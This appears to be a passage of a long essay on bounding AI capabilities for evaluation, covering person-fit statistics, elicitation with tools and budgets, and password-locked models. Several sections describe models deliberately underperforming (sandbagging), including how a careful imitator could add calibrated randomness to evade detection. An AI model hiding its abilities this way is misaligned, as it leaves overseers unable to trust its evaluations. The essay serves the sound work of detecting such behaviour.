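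| Difficulty | Log-odds of passing | Model that passes the three easiest | Model that passes the three hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.79 | 0.08 | −3.70 |
| −1 | 2.29 | 0.21 | −2.08 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.71 | 0.23 | −0.48 |
| 2 | −2.21 | 0.22 | −2.00 |
| **Total** | | **0.99** | **−8.01** |

The standard deviation is 1.20 for both models, so l_z is about +0.8 for the model that passed the three easiest tasks and −6.7 for the one that passed the three hardest. The two models have identical ability estimates, standard errors and upper limits.

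Five items are far too few to assume that l_z follows a standard normal distribution, under which a value of −6.7 or lower would occur about once in 100 billion tests. Only ten patterns contain exactly three passes, so one can calculate the probability of each directly. An honest model that passes three tasks will pass the three easiest 74% of the time and the three hardest about once in 11,000 times, which is still rare enough to justify an investigation.

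Longer tests do not remove the error entirely. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) explains that analysts have to estimate ability from the same answers whose fit they are checking. The estimate absorbs some of the misfit, so l_z varies less than a standard normal variable even when the test is long. Analysts who use normal cut-offs will therefore flag too few test-takers.

A correction by the statistician Tom Snijders subtracts the absorbed part from the variance. In Sinharay's derivation, the corrected variance for a maximum-likelihood estimate is

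Var(l) − (Σ P′ log(P/(1 − P)))² / I,

where P′ is the rate at which the chance of passing an item rises with ability, and I is the total information. In the five-task example, the correction changes −6.70 only to −6.73. If all 50 hacking tasks had the same difficulty and discrimination, however, the corrected variance would be zero. Every pattern with the same score would be equally probable, and checking the pattern would reveal nothing.

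Person-fit is equally useless for a model that captures no flags, because failing every task is the only pattern that scores zero. To check whether a model answered as usual, evaluators need to include tasks of varying difficulty that it can pass.

### What misfit has meant in human testing

Drasgow and colleagues listed several innocent reasons why a person's score might be too low. Someone may have entered a block of answers one space too far down, read easy questions in unusual but sensible ways, taken the test in an unfamiliar language, or worked so carefully that they never reached some easy questions. Scores may also be too high, for instance if someone memorised or copied answers. Any of these can make a person fail easy items while passing hard ones. Many have close parallels in AI evaluation. For example, a program may read a model's answers from the wrong place, or test answers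 may have leaked into the training data.

Drasgow and colleagues altered real SAT answer sheets to find out which problems their method could detect. They made some scores too low by replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of a person's answers with random choices, leaving questions blank at the person's usual rate. Detection improved as they altered more answers. It also improved steadily with the person's original ability, because random answers change a record less when many of the original answers were already wrong.

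By this reasoning, a highly capable model that hid its ability by failing a random third of its tasks would be fairly easy to catch. It would be harder to catch if it failed the hardest tasks instead.

Some people with unaltered answer sheets also fitted badly. In a sample of 464, Drasgow and colleagues expected about four people to score below −2.4 on a version of the index that accounts for which wrong option a person chose and treats a blank as another option, but 20 did. Eleven of the 20 had left at least 30 of the 85 questions blank, yet people who left that many blank had roughly average ability. Drasgow and colleagues concluded that excessively cautious people were scoring below their true ability, and suggested identifying and counselling them. A model that refuses some tasks is in a similar position, and evaluators could likewise record refusals as a separate kind of answer.

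Later research found large gaps in what such indices detect. Drasgow and Levine (1986), in *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores*, reported that the standardised indices were far from optimal at detecting low scores caused by poor test-taking strategies or reading problems. *Methodology Review* (2001) concluded that detection rates depend on the kind of misfit, the test's length and the person's ability.

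*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a person-fit statistic to language models' answers to medical licensing questions. Able models mostly fell within the normal range, while models with abilities below −1 produced unusual patterns of answers far more often. Weak models have the least ability to hide, so an unusual pattern alone is poor evidence of sandbagging.

Misfit does give evaluators a reason to distrust the upper limit. Sijtsma and Meijer (2001) note in *The Person Response Function as a Tool in Person-Fit Research* that answers that don't fit the statistical model can make the ability estimate inaccurate. The estimate for the model that passed the three hardest tasks could be very inaccurate. If a bug caused its two failures, evaluators should discard them, which leaves three passes out of three. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then plus infinity, so there is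 no upper limit. If the three passes came from leaked answers, discarding those leaves two failures out of two, and the estimate is minus infinity. The limit of 1.9 is unjustified in either case, and evaluators have to inspect the individual runs to find out what happened.

### When a model fits well and the limit is false

The limit can be wrong even when the fit is good. Suppose a model with an ability of 3, which would normally pass all five tasks 77% of the time, deliberately fails the two hardest and passes the rest. Evaluators estimate its ability at 0.52, with an upper limit of 1.9, and its l_z of +0.8 indicates a good fit. They conclude with 95% confidence that it would pass the hardest task at most 46% of the time, when it could pass that task 82% of the time.

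The standard error does not account for this, because it covers only chance variation in the answers of a model that is behaving as usual. Giving the model more tasks would make the result more misleading. With ten tasks at each difficulty, a model that failed the 20 hardest would receive an upper limit of 0.96, which is further from the truth but looks more precise.

On the longer test, this crude strategy might attract attention for the opposite reason. The model's record would be too orderly, with an l_z of about +2.6. An honest model with an ability of 0.52 would miss a few tasks of medium difficulty and solve one or two of the hardest. A more careful imitator would therefore pass each task with the same probability as an honest model of that ability, so its l_z would have the same distribution. This requires less than the exact imitation in Mahran's theorem, since the imitator doesn't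 need to reproduce any particular model's mistakes.

A model imitating weakness still has to know how difficult the tasks are for other models and add the right amount of randomness. Language models may not do this well by default. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development*, a language model answered the questionnaire repeatedly in the roles of 200 different people. Within each role, its answers varied only about a third as much as expected from the scale calibrated on people. A model that imitated weakness with the same regularity might be detectable. But a model trying to avoid detection would have a reason to get the randomness right, which the model in that study did not.

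Person-fit statistics also don't account for which wrong answers the model gave. Evaluators may be able to catch an imitator whose passes and failures look normal by checking for scores below chance or an unusual preference for certain answer positions.

### A trial on refusals

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried person-fit on language models they had instructed to sandbag. Their study covered 192 models and 5,255 items, but the sandbagging trial used 196 requests from HarmBench, on which a model scores a point by refusing. The items' difficulties and discriminations came from models that had not been told to sandbag.

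They then told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The extra caution could apply to every request (uniform), only to the kind of harm the model was worst at refusing (targeted), or only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase (triggered). They tested each condition with three differently worded prompts and about ten runs per prompt.

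The auditor did not know which runs were sandbagged or how the same model normally behaved. A run counted as suspicious if its l_z was below −0.87, the 10th percentile among 171 ordinary models. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, the cut-off would have been −1.28, so ordinary models varied less than the normal approximation predicts, as Sinharay's account suggests.

| Extra caution | Flagged by person-fit | Typical change in estimated ability |
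|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 90% (28 of 31) | Between +0.24 and +0.35 |
| Triggered | 97% (29 of 30) | Between +0.24 and +0.35 |
| Uniform | 35% (11 of 31) | +1.69 |

Uniform caution is harder to detect because a model that refuses more of everything looks like a stricter model. Detection also depended on the prompt's wording. Person-fit flagged seven of ten uniform runs when the prompt offered the model an incentive, but only four of 21 with the other two prompts.

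Comparing a run with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability closes much of this gap. With 40 items, this comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs as too far from the model's ordinary level, including every run that person-fit had missed with the two less detectable prompts. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs in each group.

An earlier estimate helps only if the model was behaving normally when evaluators made it. A new model has no earlier record, and a model that has sandbagged since its first test will have a consistent record. Evaluators can compare a new model with its predecessor, but a real difference in ability could be as large as one produced by sandbagging. They also need to know that they are testing the same model as before. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one online service's answers changed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness test over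 two months, when ordinary variation would explain about 2%.

An unflagged result should be more reassuring when sandbagging is targeted than when it is uniform. In the earlier example, 100 of 2,000 models sandbag. If person-fit works at the rates above and the sandbagging is targeted, the test flags 90 of those 100 models, along with 190 of the 1,900 honest ones. About a third of the flagged models are then sandbagging, and an unflagged model has a 0.6% chance of sandbagging, down from 5% before the test. If the sandbagging is uniform, that chance falls only to 3.7%.

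Applying these rates to a model that may be hiding a skill would be a mistake. The "ability" in the trial was a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the "sandbagging" was extra caution in response to a prompt, so the models' scores went up. A model that hides its hacking skill lowers its score, and the SAT research found that scores that are too low are easiest to spot in able test-takers, while scores that are too high are easiest to spot in weak ones.

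The models in the trial also had no reason to make their answers look natural. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch, and that they did not test a model trained to evade their methods. The trial is good evidence that person-fit detects crude, selective changes in behaviour, but it is an extrapolation to say that it can also detect a skilled model that fails hacking tasks on purpose.

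### Scales that do not depend on other models

An IRT difficulty depends on which models analysts used to calibrate the scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to remove this dependence by rating tasks by what they require. Their 18 scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features that make a task harder for other reasons. A written rubric describes each level from 0 to 5 or more, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate every task.

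They applied the method, called ADeLe, to 16,108 questions and 15 language models. Each model receives a profile of 18 abilities based on how its success changes as each kind of demand rises. In one simplified example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the task requires level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. The model's surplus in the third ability doesn't make up for that shortfall.

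This profile is more useful than a single score for setting an upper limit, because it identifies which ability the model lacks. It also works for tasks that no model has passed, because the rubric determines each task's rating. Evaluators could, in principle, rate a cyberattack that nobody has included in a test and compare its demands with the model's profile. That comparison requires the rubrics to capture everything that makes the attack difficult, which is a large assumption for a task unlike those used to develop the method.

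Zhou and colleagues also point out that benchmarks often become harder by combining many simple steps into one question. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the chance of an error then grows with the number of steps, so counting a failure as a lack of the underlying ability would underestimate the model. To account for this, ADeLe records the size of a task on a separate scale.

The research appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. In *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School said the research resolved a long debate about whether AI can reason. It attributed the conflicting results to tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. The difference in demands explains some of the conflict, but not whether a particular failure came from weak reasoning, a bad prompt or an output limit.

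Zhou and colleagues report that demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on fine-tuned models or numerical summaries of the text. The advantage was clearest on new tasks and new benchmarks, where an upper limit has to hold. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the project by one of the institutions behind it, by contrast describes ordinary benchmarks as unreliable guides to performance on new tasks.

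*ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, goes further and describes models' profiles as "comprehensively explaining what they can and cannot do". "Cannot" is too strong, because a method that predicts when a model will fail under test conditions predicts only its performance. If a model sandbagged consistently while evaluators measured its profile, they would correctly predict that it would fail similar tests but wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability.

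The profiles also depend on how much a model reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length before answering scored higher on quantitative and logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, and understanding other minds. Evaluators who measure a profile with little reasoning and no tools may therefore set too low an upper limit on what the same model can do with more reasoning and with tools.

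## How far more attempts, better prompts and tools raise scores

The simplest way to press a model harder is to run the same test again. Suppose a model attempts one hacking task 50 times, starting afresh each time, and never captures the flag. If it succeeds at a fraction p of attempts, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability drops to 5%:

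(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 50, the limit is about 5.8% per attempt.

Fifty failures in a row can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate of 5.8% per attempt. A model with that rate would fail 50 times in a row with probability 5%, and 100 times in a row with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. An attacker who tried 100 times would therefore have a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this attacker has at most a 5% chance, evaluators would need about 5,840 failures in a row, or roughly 58 for every attempt the attacker can make.

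This is the worst case consistent with the data, but a model that can never do the task would also fail 50 times. Repeated attempts help attackers only if they can tell which one worked and can tolerate the failures. Capturing a flag makes success obvious, but on a live network the first dozen failures may alert the defenders.

If the 50 failures are instead single attempts at 50 different tasks, the 5.8% is an upper limit only on the average success rate across the pool of tasks they came from. A model with that average might succeed 5.8% of the time on every task, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve 5.8% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts would not raise its score. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, but 50 attempts at one task give little information about any other task.

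Correlated failures raise the limit. In the earlier example of Kaur's correction, 50 tasks count as about 26, so the limit rises to 10.8%. If one bug stopped every run, the 50 tasks count as one and the limit is 95%.

Repeated attempts with the same prompt and tools don't have this problem if they are sampled independently, but the resulting limit applies only to that prompt and those tools.

### Failing sometimes and failing every time

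Researchers often report repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the success rate p were known, this would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers run a task n times, count c successes, and work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, or C(c, k) / C(n, k).

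Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used both measures, with six runs per question and k = 4. The two can give opposite impressions of the same model:

| Successes in six runs | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

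The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered 69% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries at each question in a family, it would get at least one of the 16 answers right in 98.8% of families, but all 16 right in only 18.6%. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 100% and 92.4%. Someone who saw only a few of these models' wrong answers could easily conclude that a model can't answer a kind of question that it sometimes gets right.

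Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model answered correctly in only some of its six runs, and the rest came from questions it got wrong in all six. Failing all six runs doesn't show that a model can't answer a question, because the upper limit on its success rate is still 39%. The pass@4 formula gives exactly zero in this case, but this is only an estimate of the model's success rate over four attempts.

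The close variants are more informative. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly in every run. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A model that always answers three such variants correctly has the general ability, so its failures on the fourth must come from a much narrower gap.

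Kelly and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 between failures within a family. Under Kaur's correction, 50 questions from such families would count as 31 to 39 independent ones. Failures on hacking tasks that share a type of flaw may be more strongly correlated. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, so their failure rates are higher than one would expect for easy questions in general.

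They also measured an elicitation gap without changing the weights, by varying how much the models reasoned. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of families with minimal reasoning and in 44.7% with high reasoning. For Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort raised the score from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Failure at low effort was therefore poor evidence of inability in mathematics, but much better evidence in vision.

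### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

Tools can make an even larger difference. In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests. In some of the tests, language models had to produce an input that would exploit a small, randomly generated program with flaws.

In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to supply text that was too long for the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrote a number stored nearby. Changing the number earned 0.5 points, and changing it to a value in the required range earned 1 point. A second set of tests covered a wider variety of memory flaws and gave no partial credit.

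Most models scored 0 on buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, challenged how the tests had measured ability. They pointed out that the model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the answer, with no room to reason and no way to check its work.

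Their system, Project Naptime, removed these restrictions. The model could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts, and watch the program in a debugger. When the model reported a solution, the system automatically checked whether the attack worked. The system made up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, with the weights unchanged throughout.

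| Test | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory flaws | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory flaws, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Some of the generated programs had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime's corrected score over 20 attempts was 0.55, down from 0.76.

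Better crash detection also raised the scores in both memory-flaw rows. Before the correction, adding a tool that catches memory errors as a program runs raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with the original prompt from 0.16 to 0.32, so half of the higher score depended on how the evaluators detected success.

In their announcement, Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement of "up to 20x" on buffer overflows, from 0.05 in the original paper to 1.00. This figure compares an average score for single attempts with the best of ten or more. With one attempt, Naptime scored 0.71, still about 14 times the published score. For memory flaws, the announcement gives a starting score of 0.24, but its table lists GPT-4 Turbo's published score as 0.16.

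On buffer overflows, tools helped far more than repetition. Twenty attempts with the original prompt scored only 0.20, all from partial successes. On memory flaws, tools barely changed the result of a single attempt but made further attempts much more productive. On the corrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.22 on its first attempt with Naptime, compared with 0.27 with the original prompt. After 20 attempts, it reached 0.58 with Naptime and 0.32 with the original prompt. An evaluator who tried the tools only once could have wrongly concluded that they were useless.

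Glazunov and Brand also added one sentence to the original prompt to explain that the model had to exploit a flaw in the program. This raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's buffer overflow score with Naptime and 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Naptime's results discredited the low scores, but they didn't show that models of the time could disrupt real attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they would matter to researchers' daily work, because real research involves working out where in a large system to look. Models soon made some of that progress. Willison (2024) reported in November that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

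### Why METR found much smaller gains

Another 2024 experiment gave a very different impression. METR (2024) ran a series of increasingly elaborate agents on 195 tasks. Some comparisons changed the model, from the base version of GPT-4 to versions that OpenAI had trained further. Others kept one version of GPT-4 and changed only the scaffold.

OpenAI's further training raised the score by 26 percentage points, about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. METR's changes to prompts and tools brought smaller gains that were not statistically significant. With 195 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a modest real gain could be hard to detect.

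Different starting points help explain why METR's result differs from Naptime's. METR started with a scaffold that already let GPT-4 act as an agent, while Naptime's starting point was the CyberSecEval prompt, which gave the model one reply and no space to reason. It is much easier to improve on a bad setup than on a reasonable one. METR's result is therefore encouraging for evaluators who start with a competent agent, though it comes from one team's attempts with a now very old model.

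METR used new tasks instead of the ones it had used while developing its scaffold, which reduced the risk of overfitting. But it warned that it may have chosen tasks of just the right difficulty for the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the effect of the improvements.

### Larger budgets

More recent agents can work on a task for much longer, so a test that stops them early may miss what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular studied this in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also found that the latest models did better still with more than 100 million.

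Larger token budgets also improved results on other kinds of work. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Larger budgets raised scores by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions.

The benefit of a larger token budget depends on the model. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of the AISI and Irregular work, explains that older models soon stopped improving because they planned poorly and lost track of what they had done. Models released after November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. A token limit that was ample for one generation can therefore be too low to show much of what the next can do.

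At 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The amateur attacker in Goemans and colleagues' template has $1,000, enough for about 100 average runs at one task. Fifty failed runs would cost evaluators $500, but by the calculation above, they could not rule out a chance as high as 99.75% that the attacker would succeed. Ruling out a chance above 5% by repetition alone would cost about $58,000 for a single task. Evaluators will usually do better to spend some of that money on improving the agent and reading its failed runs.

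Stating the budget makes a result easier to interpret. AISI specifies a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours, so there were too few failures to determine an upper limit.

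### What published failures leave out

Readers of published research often can't tell how hard anyone tried to get the model's best performance. For *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised that September, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in areas such as medicine, law and coding.

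They measured how far behind the tested models were using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they compared the best model it tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

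The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. The median would rise to 14.84 if they assumed no delay and fall to 3.83 if they assumed a delay of a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52. Published evaluations did lag behind, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

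Most of this lag comes from testing older or cheaper models, rather than from weak elicitation of any one model. Missing information about settings is more relevant here. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that could use tools disclosed whether the models used them, and 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied. A reader who learns that a model failed usually can't tell whether it had the tools an attacker would give it.

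*Frontier Lag* gives an illustration in which nine downgrades lower a score on a software benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%. Several of the downgrades also replace the model with an older one, and the effects of most of the nine are estimated from other comparisons, so the drop shouldn't be read as the effect of poor elicitation.

Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to test models further behind the frontier than other papers did. They found no clear difference, so the lag doesn't seem specific to papers that report failures. They didn't repeat any of the evaluations, and some of the published failures may persist in newer models with better settings.

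### Looking for the best case

Measuring the most an agent can do takes a different kind of test from measuring its average score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) recommends giving agents a few long, realistic tasks with ample resources and studying closely what they do. This doesn't require the large sample that an average does, because one success shows that something is possible. Using only a few tasks also makes expensive attempts affordable. One experiment the paper discusses, in which agents built a C compiler, cost about $20,000.

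They also let people help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a broken program or a CAPTCHA. This would be impractical for hundreds of tasks, but without it an agent might fail a month-long task because of one login screen.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the approach by asking an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. After two practice runs to find problems in the setup, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

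People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own requirement to approve the release, or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. An automatic benchmark might have counted any of the five as a failure. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

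Strictly speaking, the agent's success with the app sets a lower bound on capability, although Kapoor and colleagues describe such tests as a way to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve. If the agent had failed, the single run would have given a statistical upper limit of 95% on its success rate. The record of its actions might have supported a stronger conclusion, for instance if the agent had repeatedly misunderstood the same form despite help with everything else.

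The researchers also told the agent that they were evaluating it. They reasoned correctly that success would demonstrate the capability whether or not the agent knew this. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to failure, because an agent that knows it is being tested could fail on purpose.

### Whether a plateau justifies a bound

If the score stops rising as evaluators put in more effort, they may conclude that they have found the model's limit. Goemans and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to improve a scaffold until further changes help little. Barnett and Thiergart would object that the next technique may help a lot.

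Evidence on whether gains level off is mixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, in every release period examined, performance levelled off once models used more than some number of tokens. It also reports that making up for a tenfold cut in training took about 25 times as much computing per answer.

AISI, by contrast, saw its newest models keep improving at very large budgets. The two findings come from different tests and may both be right. AISI plots budgets on a scale where each step is ten times the last, so a steady rise on its graph means that each equal gain takes about ten times as much budget as the one before. On an ordinary graph, scores that rise this way can look like they have reached a plateau, even if they never stop improving.

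Even a curve that really does look flat can start rising again. Imagine 100 tasks, of which a model solves 30 half the time, 20 once in 100 attempts, and 50 never. The expected number of tasks solved at least once is:

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 42.7 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 |

An evaluator who stopped at 20 attempts might put the limit at around 34 tasks, well below the 50 that the model can sometimes solve. To make this mistake less likely, the graph should cover several tenfold increases in effort and extend beyond the most effort the attacker could make.

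For each level of effort, an evaluation report should show the best score from any setup that used no more than that much effort. It should also mark where evaluators changed the prompt, added a tool or let the agent work for longer, so that readers can see which kind of effort has stopped helping. Engineers' time belongs in a separate column or graph, because a scaffold that took a month to build may cost almost nothing to run. Kapoor and colleagues similarly recommend reporting results with their cost, so that readers can judge whether spending more would help.

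Choosing the highest-scoring of many setups also inflates the estimate. If 20 setups each have a true success rate of 30%, and evaluators test each on a separate random set of 50 tasks, the best will score about 42% on average by luck alone. Evaluators should therefore choose the setup on one set of tasks and measure it on another. An estimate that is too high is the safer error for an upper bound, but it can also make scores seem to keep rising after they have leveled off.

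The Naptime experiment shows that a new tool can raise scores after more attempts have stopped helping. On the corrected memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo with the original prompt scored 0.26 with one attempt, 0.32 with ten and 0.32 with 20. With Naptime, the same model scored 0.32, 0.51 and 0.55. The plateau at 0.32 showed that more attempts with the original prompt were of little use, but it didn't limit what the model could do with a debugger.

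How an agent's steps are divided among attempts can matter as much as the total number of steps. On the uncorrected memory tests, Glazunov and Brand gave Gemini 1.5 Pro either 40 attempts of up to 16 steps or 20 attempts of up to 32 steps. Both settings allow up to 640 steps, but the first scored 0.68 and the second 0.76. If evaluators increase only the number of attempts, scores may stop rising even though longer attempts would raise them further.

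A plateau is better evidence of a limit if several quite different methods level off at about the same score, and if the remaining failures have causes that the available tools can't fix. AISI and Irregular traced older models' failures to poor tracking of what they had already done. That cause doesn't meet the second condition very well, because a scaffold can keep notes for a model. Running out of tokens doesn't meet it at all.

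When both conditions hold, a plateau justifies a bound on what people can get from the model with similar methods and a similar budget. The developer also needs a safety margin to cover new tools. Past gains are an uncertain guide to how large that margin should be, since METR's changes to GPT-4's scaffold made little difference, while Naptime increased fivefold GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score over 20 attempts.

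## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Unlike better prompts and tools, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which makes both success and failure harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators take the model that captured no flags, fine-tune it on 200 solved hacking tasks, and repeat the test. If it now captures 15 flags, it may have had the ability all along or learned it from the 200 tasks. If it still captures none, it may be unable to hack, or the training may have been poor.

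When a fine-tuned model succeeds, whether the training revealed the ability or taught it matters more for some claims than for others. A thief who steals the weights can fine-tune them too, and a taught ability is as useful to the thief as a revealed one. So if evaluators want to bound what people can get from the weights on a stated budget, the 15 flags count against the model either way. The distinction matters for claims about the original model, such as what a customer who can only send prompts might get from it, or whether it was sandbagging in the first test. The doubt about a failure affects all of these claims.

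### Where to draw the line

OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early model for writing code, gave a working definition. It counted an ability as latent if fine-tuning could bring it out with much less data than the model's pre-training used. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.)

This standard is generous because pre-training uses so much data. If a model was pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on another billion would add only one ten-thousandth. But a billion tokens is about 10,000 books, and that many books about hacking could teach the model a great deal.

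*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't. This definition excludes any ability that appears only after fine-tuning, however little training it takes.

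The boundary between prompting and training is blurred. Redwood Research counts optimising a "soft prompt" as fine-tuning, although this can mean adjusting only numbers placed before the input. It seems better to treat the difference between revealing an ability and teaching it as a matter of degree, and to ask how much training the model needed to succeed.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to find out how well fine-tuning reveals an ability that a model certainly has. They knew of few natural examples, so they made their own.

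"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" trained a capable model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Deepseek Coder, on two kinds of examples. When the prompt contained a password, the example showed a good answer; otherwise, it showed an answer from a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. The paper then tried to recover the good performance without using the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on coding and mathematics problems, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of the recovered ability must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer conveys so little about how to answer the next question.

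The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When fine-tuned on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below its own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Training on one category of mathematics problems also unlocked the others, and training on either code or mathematics helped with both. Unlocking often spread this way even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Training on a subject that the researchers had not locked was not very effective, so evaluators who train on harmless tasks instead of dangerous ones may not unlock the dangerous abilities.

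Evaluators who lack good demonstrations may still be able to check answers, as they can with a captured flag. They can then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In one method, Greenblatt and colleagues had the model attempt 640 problems once each, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times.

RL recovered most of the hidden performance in code if the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. In mathematics, a model imitating Pythia-1B found correct solutions so rarely that RL had little to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has only about a 6% chance of including a success. Even if it does, the other 63 answers chosen for training will usually be wrong. Training the model on some mediocre demonstrations before RL often helped, because it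 gave the model a better starting point.

These locks may have been easy to remove only because fine-tuning had put them there. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training small networks from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, with some networks locked from the start. Those networks took two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that had learned the functions before being locked, but the amount was still small.

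### Harder locks

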